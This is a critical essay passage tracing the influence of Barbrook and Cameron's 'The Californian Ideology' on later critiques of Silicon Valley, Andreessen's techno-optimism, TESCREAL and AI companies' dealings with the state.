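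By 2015 many former enthusiasts had despaired of the internet because of corporate control and American surveillance. Barbrook dismisses their pessimism as a "newly fashionable pose" and cites against it Minitel and free software, whose volunteers organise work online without paying one another. These examples show that computers don't have to serve big companies, but they don't show that the companies are unlikely to win.

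The examples also conflict. Minitel charged its users, and Barbrook told Sheffield that it therefore paid the people who made its content and did not depend on advertising and "free labor". In 2015 he had celebrated unpaid contributions as the beginning of something better than capitalism, but by 2023 he was treating the web's dependence on them as a weakness.

### The interview with Nathan Schneider

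In *Polemic Becomes Canon*, Schneider (2023) asked Barbrook what evidence the essay had used besides *Wired*. Barbrook replied that he and Cameron had done no research in the Bay Area. They were busy getting a master's course in hypermedia approved, writing its syllabus and raising money for it, so they used the books and magazines on their shelves and whatever they could find online. Barbrook had some knowledge of America, but not of what Californian programmers believed in 1995. He had spent the summer of 1981 in California for his doctorate, and Daniel Bell, the sociologist of "post-industrial society" whom the essay cites, used to come to dinner at his parents' house.

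Barbrook says that he and Cameron were also "trying rather shamelessly" to attract students with the essay, which is why its conclusion has so much "inspiring stuff about digital artisans". They had a reason to flatter the people whose beliefs they were criticising, so readers should probably not treat the conclusion as a sober forecast of what such workers would do. The course went well until dot-com companies began luring students away with enormous salaries. Former students later told Barbrook that the software he had taught them was obsolete, but that they still used terms like "post-Fordism" and "gift economy" when pitching for work.

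Both men were bothered that European readers praised the essay as anti-American. Barbrook says they opposed the American empire, not Americans, and that readers ignored their careful praise of California's do-it-yourself culture. The text supports him. It recommends the "entrepreneurial zeal and can-do attitude" of the Californian New Right to Europeans, and it credits West Coast radicals with pioneering causes such as gay liberation. But it also compares California to a slave plantation, and some readers were always likely to enjoy that criticism more than the praise.

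When Schneider asked whether the essay had got anything wrong, Barbrook said, "I don't think so." His only reservation was that it only implied how the Soviet collapse made American capitalism look like the only option. Yet in the same interview he praised Turner for showing that *Wired*'s editors came from a group that "was never on the left". Barbrook presents this as finer detail, but it is a substantial correction, because the 1995 essay traced the ideology to the New Left. Turner's finding also weakens Barbrook's complaint that *Wired* claimed the hippies' legacy.

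Barbrook was less generous about the scholars in the special section where the interview appeared, complaining that they "happily talk about sexism and racism" but avoid class. He thought the ideology belongs to a new "labor aristocracy", somewhere between small business owners and well-paid workers, and persuades these people to side with large corporations. Schneider answered that talk of class can hide other kinds of difference. Barbrook has a point about the articles, since without discussing class it is hard to say whose interests the ideology serves. But he offered little evidence for his further claim that the British establishment encourages identity politics to keep workers divided. The 1995 essay was more careful, insisting that any serious movement for emancipation had to include feminism and ethnic identity.

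They also disagreed about the word "feudalism", which Schneider had used to describe how administrators rule online communities. Barbrook objected that a feudal lord drew power from the number of people who depended on him, whereas the owner of a platform is simply a capitalist. Barbrook is right about the economics, but Schneider had said he was describing social relations, not economics. Their views on social relations are closer than this disagreement suggests. Barbrook called the WELL a "benevolent dictatorship", and he recalled friends who worked on Linux telling him the project would have fallen apart as a pure cooperative.

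Barbrook thinks the ideology shifts to a new technology whenever an old one becomes ordinary. Writing apps was glamorous for a few years and is now "just another job", and workers in such jobs begin to join unions. He said "the Californian Ideology reproduces itself again" in crypto and AI, because they bring back the old mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. But he also said that driverless cars were as far from the ideology as one could get, because they need a big corporation with a great deal of computing power. By that standard, the leading AI companies would not fit the ideology either. Schneider suggested that the ideology is partly about making a corporate project look like something else. Barbrook agreed that this was the next step and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who started Amazon in a garage because Apple had started in one, although he could have used an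 office. On this broader view, the leading AI companies could fit the ideology, but so could the makers of driverless cars.

Diggit Magazine's *Richard Barbrook on The Californian Ideology and the future*, which dates from the pandemic, reports that he would now write "The Shenzhen Ideology", about China. He thought China's response to COVID-19 showed that it had learned to use technology for social purposes, and he wanted Europe to develop a democratic alternative to both Chinese and American surveillance. He told Schneider that the idea for "The Shenzhen Ideology" came from a YouTube documentary he watched while ill with long COVID. The documentary showed a start-up in Shenzhen with a quotation from Mao on the wall.

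The parallel is neat, since both creeds use the language of revolution to sell companies. But one wall in a documentary is even weaker evidence than a shelf of *Wired*. The hostility to the state that held the Californian mixture together is also missing. The pandemic example has become less convincing too, because China abruptly dropped its COVID controls in December 2022 after public protests.

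### Whether exposing an ideology changes anything

Barbrook complained mainly that contributors to the special section wrote "as if ideology creates reality". He calls ideology an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of economic conditions with no power of its own. In the 2015 preface he explains this by contrasting Lenin with Marx. Lenin believed that the ruling class stayed in power by imposing its ideas through the media, schools and churches, so revolutionaries had to discredit those ideas. Marx and Engels, whose book *The German Ideology* gave the essay its title, believed that material conditions shape what people think. Cameron had learned Lenin's method in a Trotskyist group, and it amused him that so many readers thought the essay was an example of it. According to Barbrook, *Wired*'s most convincing argument was that people were building the internet on the West Coast, which no polemic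 could refute.

Hepp and colleagues, who edited the section, place the essay in the tradition of the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall, although Barbrook had ridiculed the contributors for quoting Hall. Hall defined ideology as the "mental framework" of language, concepts and images that classes and other groups use to make sense of society. He wanted to know how these frameworks help keep capitalism going. If they do, criticising them is more worthwhile than Barbrook suggests.

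The essay fits Hall's view better than Barbrook's. Cameron's English acquaintances opposed privatising health care but favoured a free market online, and he blamed a magazine for the difference. Their economic position doesn't explain the difference very well, because it was the same in both cases. Barbrook and Cameron also complained that a European Commission report had recommended the Californian model, which would hardly have mattered if ideas had no effect on policy. Barbrook later told Sheffield, when describing the Cold War, that "the fantasies instead have to come first to get the funding". A Marxist could reply that superpower rivalry decided which fantasies got the money, but the fantasies would still be part of the reason the internet exists.

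Barbrook also claims, more modestly, that criticism achieves nothing unless people act on it, for example by organising a strike or winning an election. This claim is much easier to defend, because his own students had studied the critique with the people who wrote it, and many still left when a company offered to triple their wages.

The essay changed how people talk about Silicon Valley. Barbrook was annoyed when he first saw someone use the phrase without citing him, then decided it was a sign of success. A student at a Californian university told him she had written an essay on his article, and he found it was on the reading list there. *The Long Boom*, a book that grew out of a *Wired* article, had a chapter called "The American Ideology", which he took as a homage. In 2025 Schneider wrote that the critique had become "a badge of honor for the new tech right". None of this is evidence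 that the essay changed what a company or a government did, and Barbrook says that the ideology "of course just carried on".

Besides writing criticism, Barbrook wrote a digital manifesto for Jeremy Corbyn, then the left-wing leader of the Labour Party, and helped make *CorbynRun*, a game for the 2017 general election, which Labour lost. He says the game got more than 1.6 million impressions. He also spoke at the first conference on "platform cooperativism", a movement for online platforms owned by their workers or users, but Hepp and colleagues report that such cooperatives have yet to offer a serious counterweight to investor-backed companies. These failures don't prove that criticism would have worked better, and Labour's defeat is little evidence of what a Corbyn government might have done.

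Barbrook told Schneider that the critique will end when the conditions that produced the ideology end. He saw early signs of this in the praise for state planning in *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, and *Palladium*, which he described as right-wing Hegelian. But the American government had just rescued Silicon Valley Bank, which he took as proof that the state was still protecting the digital marketplace from its own failures. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the essay since 2023.

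## The essay in critiques of AI companies and AI hype

In August 2025, thirty years after the essay came out, Schneider wrote that the Californian Ideology had returned with the AI boom, "if it ever really left". The ideology had seemed to be retreating during Donald Trump's first term. Tech workers staged walkouts, formed unions and made their employers drop contracts for military, surveillance and immigration software. The "trust and safety" teams that deal with harmful content had real influence at social media companies. Chief executives later dismissed many of those teams, first at Twitter and then almost everywhere. They cited competition with China to justify taking military contracts, and workers protested less once AI could write code and threaten their jobs. Several tech chief executives stood behind Trump at his second inauguration.

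These events are better evidence of a shift in power than of a shift in belief. The protests came from employees, and Schneider does not show that the owners ever agreed with them. Once the employees lost their leverage, the owners could do what they may have wanted all along.

Schneider also proposes the term "innovation amnesia" for the tendency to forget past social arrangements when a new technology undermines them. For example, people enjoy ride-hailing apps that break labour laws instead of building decent public transport, and admire Amazon's efficiency instead of modernising antitrust law. The term fits labour laws better than public transport, because many American cities never had decent public transport to forget. But the idea does explain how people can act like technological determinists without believing in determinism, since they can neglect politics without anyone arguing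 that it is pointless if an app arrives before the legislation.

Schneider's strongest evidence comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and longtime Democrat who switched his support to Trump. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Andreessen on a New York Times podcast on 17 January 2025, and the paper later reissued the interview as *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025). Schneider quotes Andreessen as saying that "the Californian ideology was real and correct" and that the Valley had always embodied a version of it.

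Andreessen was explaining why he had changed sides. In another passage, quoted in the blog post *Ross Douthat and Marc Andreessen in The New York Times*, he complained that "the kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way" and became radical Marxists of some kind. The blogger replied that Bernie Sanders just wants universal healthcare and well-enforced antitrust rules. On Schneider's reading, Andreessen wanted the old ideology back because he wanted "capitalism to be capitalist again". The remark proves that he knew the name, but not that he had read the essay. It also shows a limit of ideology critique, which works best on people who hide the interest behind their ideas, whereas Andreessen defends capitalism openly.

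### Andreessen's manifesto, point by point

Andreessen had already set out his beliefs at length in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. The manifesto has a list of more than fifty "patron saints" instead of notes. The list includes Louis Rossetto and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, Stewart Brand and Buckminster Fuller. This is much better evidence of continuity than a similar tone would be, because Andreessen names as his teachers the people Barbrook and Cameron were attacking.

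The charge of technological determinism only partly fits Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He believes that technology and markets form a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Nick Land, and that it "spirals continuously upward". He also cites Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, according to which each technological advance speeds up the next. But he then calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to make sure the law comes true, which would be unnecessary if it held regardless of what people did. He also quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined", and calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder", which makes sense only if people are able to delay it.

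Andreessen thinks people can choose how fast technology advances, but he sees only one good direction for it. Barbrook and Cameron said determinism makes political debate meaningless. Andreessen joins the debate but treats his opponents' position as a sickness. He lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign", and he says the people it has captured suffer from resentment.

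The essay's account of the market as a force of nature fits Andreessen much better. He calls the market economy an "evolutionary, adaptive system" and writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." Kelly equated markets with evolution in the 1990s, and the comparison has the same weakness now, because evolution also produces parasites. Andreessen counts their economic equivalents, monopolies and cartels, among his enemies, but he offers no argument for his claim that markets prevent them.

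Andreessen plays down the public funding that "The Californian Ideology" emphasised. He writes, "We had a problem of isolation, so we invented the Internet," without mentioning that the American military paid for the early network. He has good reason to know this, because as a student he helped write Mosaic, the browser that popularised the web, at a federally funded supercomputing centre. He mentions basic research only as one of the things that wealth from markets can pay for. He also calls central planning a "doom loop" but praises Richard Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000.

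Andreessen portrays the entrepreneur as a hero who rebels against the status quo, conquers dragons and brings home "the spoils for our community". He supports this with the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces. The other 98% goes to society, so Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". The estimate is serious evidence against the view that inventors take most of the gains. But it doesn't address the essay's complaint that entrepreneurs get credit for what governments and hobbyists built, or show how the 98% is divided among the rest of society.

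Andreessen's manifesto doesn't mention the hidden labour of the workers who make the chips or label the training data. "All the machines work for us," he writes, and he describes AI as "literally making sand think". However, he doesn't dream of replacing human servants with safer ones, the motive the essay attributed to Californians. He expects technology to raise wages and create jobs forever. He rejects a universal basic income, saying it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". A decade earlier, Schneider had reported on Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for the idea.

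Andreessen keeps little of the counterculture. He borrows Fuller's idea of doing more with less and calls technology "liberatory" of the human soul. But he wants each person to use a thousand times more energy, and he attacks "sustainability" and "the limits of growth", which many readers of the *Whole Earth Catalog* took seriously. Another of his saints is John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Curtis's link between Rand and Silicon Valley was weak for the 1960s, but it holds for at least one powerful investor in 2023.

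### Gebru and Torres on the roots of AGI

Barbrook and Cameron treated the Extropians as a symptom of Californian individualism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give them a larger part. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at nearly any mental task. They trace the goal to a "bundle" of seven ideologies and name it TESCREAL after their initials:

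- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism, which adds the hope of overcoming human limits altogether.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive fairly soon and transform everything.
- Cosmism, which looks forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space.
- Rationalism, in this case the community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason and decide.
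- Effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible on the basis of evidence.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to Gebru and Torres, the values behind this bundle come from Anglo-American eugenics, and the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people working on AGI. They say talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, rather than a single system that is supposed to know everything.

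The abstract of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's "The TESCREAL Bundle" doesn't mention "The Californian Ideology". They didn't need the essay, because Torres had been a longtermist philosopher and knew the movement from the inside. Their argument starts with eugenics, whereas Barbrook and Cameron barely discuss it and start with the politics of the 1960s. Both works discuss the Extropians, but this is a resemblance rather than a sign of influence, and other writers connected the two later.

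The main objection, from Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Torres and Gebru put both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Andreessen's manifesto supports Brennan's objection, since it lists "existential risk" first among the names of the campaign he is fighting.

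Brennan concedes that the TESCREAL label is useful to outsiders. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech, and a newcomer to Silicon Valley would notice that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both think that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. That seems right, but two people can share premises and still want opposite things. TESCREAL works better as a history of where the idea of AGI found its early supporters than as a description of what AI companies want now. The part about eugenics needs more evidence, because we can't infer what people believe today from the ancestry of their ideas.

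### Recent critics who cite the essay

Boucher and McAvan (2026), literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, join the two theories in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, calling the essay "seminal" and TESCREAL the ideology's "most recent mutation". They ask why so many rich men in the AI business love Iain M. Banks, a socialist whose Culture novels depict a society without money or work, run by benevolent machines. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have all recommended Banks, as has Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future".

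Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture novels give these executives an excuse for the upheaval AI may cause in the short term, which is that abundance will follow. In the books, a secret service called Special Circumstances does wicked things for good ends. A favourite novel is weak evidence of anyone's motives, and Boucher and McAvan acknowledge that fiction doesn't determine what executives do. But they show that the mixture of left-wing dreams and private business that Barbrook and Cameron described has survived in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, praised the Culture's values in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He took the title from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, a writer of the San Francisco counterculture. Curtis had already named his television series after the same poem.

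Boucher and McAvan base their case against longtermism on a calculation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If every life counts equally, the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive in the middle of this century make up one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total. Boucher and McAvan compare this to a single drop of water in the oceans of as many Earths as there are grains of sand on ours, and call the implications "genocidal". The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that longtermists would sacrifice the living. Brennan points out that longtermists generally treat arguments for killing people for a tiny reduction in risk as paradoxes to solve, and that what is good for people now is usually good for their descendants.

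They also revive the essay's "robot slaves" metaphor and describe both the egalitarian and the far-right heirs of the ideology as "pro-slavery", but they leave out the metaphor's sensible point that the machine conceals the work of badly paid people.

*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of how workers in the computing industry organise, cites the essay for the claim that the ideology hides the labour behind digital systems. It quotes Barbrook and Cameron's statement that the Californian vision "depends upon a willful blindness towards the other", but the original sentence continues, and refers to the other, less positive features of life on the West Coast, such as racism and poverty. The shortened version makes "the other" sound like a group of people. The mistake does little harm to the argument, since poor workers were among those Californians overlooked, but it shows how the meaning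 of a much-quoted essay can change as scholars pass it on.

Some sources are weaker evidence of the essay's influence. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a discourse analysis of AI executives, lists the essay in its references, alongside work by later critics of technological fixes such as Evgeny Morozov. David Karpf's book *Vaporware, Inc.*, the subject of an interview by Riley (2026) in *Back to the Futurity*, merely makes a similar argument, that Silicon Valley sells the future to control the present.

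### AI companies and the state

AI companies do not act as if they want the state to disappear. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license developers of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both dealt with the American military. In November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

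The military contracts are the easiest of these to reconcile with the essay. Barbrook and Cameron accused Californian companies of taking public money while preaching against the state. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, lists current forms of state support, including subsidies for chip makers and data centres, helpful trade policies and a military that relies on AI. The companies now ask for this help openly and in the name of national strength, which somewhat weakens Barbrook and Cameron's charge of hypocrisy.

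Altman's request is more awkward. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, explain it without reference to the essay. They argue that established companies can benefit from regulation they help to write, because the rules make it harder for newcomers to compete, as American railway owners understood long ago. They add that Altman echoed Joe Biden's policy on safe AI and then fell in line with Trump's order to remove barriers. They also note that talk of inevitability helps companies to ask governments for support. Companies can argue that if powerful AI is certain to arrive, the only question is whether the "good guys" build it first, and that they need data centres and electricity to do so. Companies now use determinism, which in 1995 was an argument for keeping the state out, to argue for subsidies.

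This is a convincing account of Altman, but Vertesi and colleagues extend it so far that almost nothing could count against it. They call safety work and public requests for regulation "decoys" that draw attention away from the growing power of a few companies and investors. They think even critics help the industry when they argue about what AI can do. On this theory, a company looks self-interested whether it opposes regulation or asks for it.

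Amodei's delay is a better test, because delaying a product usually costs a company money. The delay was only six weeks, and a reputation for caution may attract customers, so commercial motives could partly explain it. But Anthropic's founders mostly left OpenAI because they thought it was neglecting the risk that AI could destroy humanity. People who fear this don't believe that technology and free markets will deliver freedom by themselves. The Californian Ideology therefore describes Andreessen quite well but Amodei rather badly. The rationalist and effective altruist parts of TESCREAL are more informative about Amodei, though the bundle as a whole is not. Barbrook doesn't address this difference between the two men when he remarks that the ideology reproduces itself in AI.

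### Critiques that need AI to be weak

Barbrook and Cameron wrote that people will always have to invent, build and maintain machines. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so people do less of the inventing and building every year. They still construct the data centres, make the chips and label data, often in countries where wages are low. Machines may continue to depend on human work for some time, but the essay's claim that they always will is no longer a safe assumption.

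The change also affects the essay's account of class, which held that the digital artisans liked the market because they were hard to replace. If AI can do much of a programmer's job, that explanation no longer applies. Barbrook's theory that material conditions shape ideas implies that programmers should gradually lose their faith in the market. Schneider sees the opposite so far, at least in public, because the threat to their jobs has made them quieter.

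Many left-wing critics go further than the essay and treat AI's abilities as mostly an illusion. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* collects examples, including one from *The Nation* that compares what AI "knows" to what a calculator knows. Boucher and McAvan wrote that current models were "nowhere near autonomous intellectual performance", though they thought it highly credible that companies would reach a narrowly defined AGI between 2027 and 2032. In November 2026, nine months after their article came out, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis thanks to AI.

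Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that critics should not depend on accusations of hype. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something it can't, so the accusation is about whether the tool works. The harms that concern them are political and would continue even if every company told the truth. One of their examples is "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with American foreign policy. Its mistakes help to frighten people into silence, because nobody can tell who will be next, but the programme would still punish people for their speech if it were perfectly accurate.

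Their other main example is wages. A company that threatens to replace its staff with AI can hold down their pay even if it never carries out the threat. Blix and Glimmer expect AI to offer a somewhat worse product at a much lower price, as IKEA and fast fashion do, leaving fewer mid-level jobs. They underestimate AI, and their claim that models are incapable of telling truth from "bullshit" has become hard to defend. But their argument about wages is stronger if they are wrong about quality, because a better substitute gives employers more bargaining power.

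Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who falls somewhere between the two kinds of critic. When asked which technology was most overhyped, she replied that venture capital as a business "needs to be understood as requiring hype". Investors need people to believe in a large future market before it exists, whether or not the product eventually works. With the web, for example, many of the wild promises in *Wired* came true, but dot-com investors still lost fortunes in 2000, and a few companies ended up owning most of what remained.
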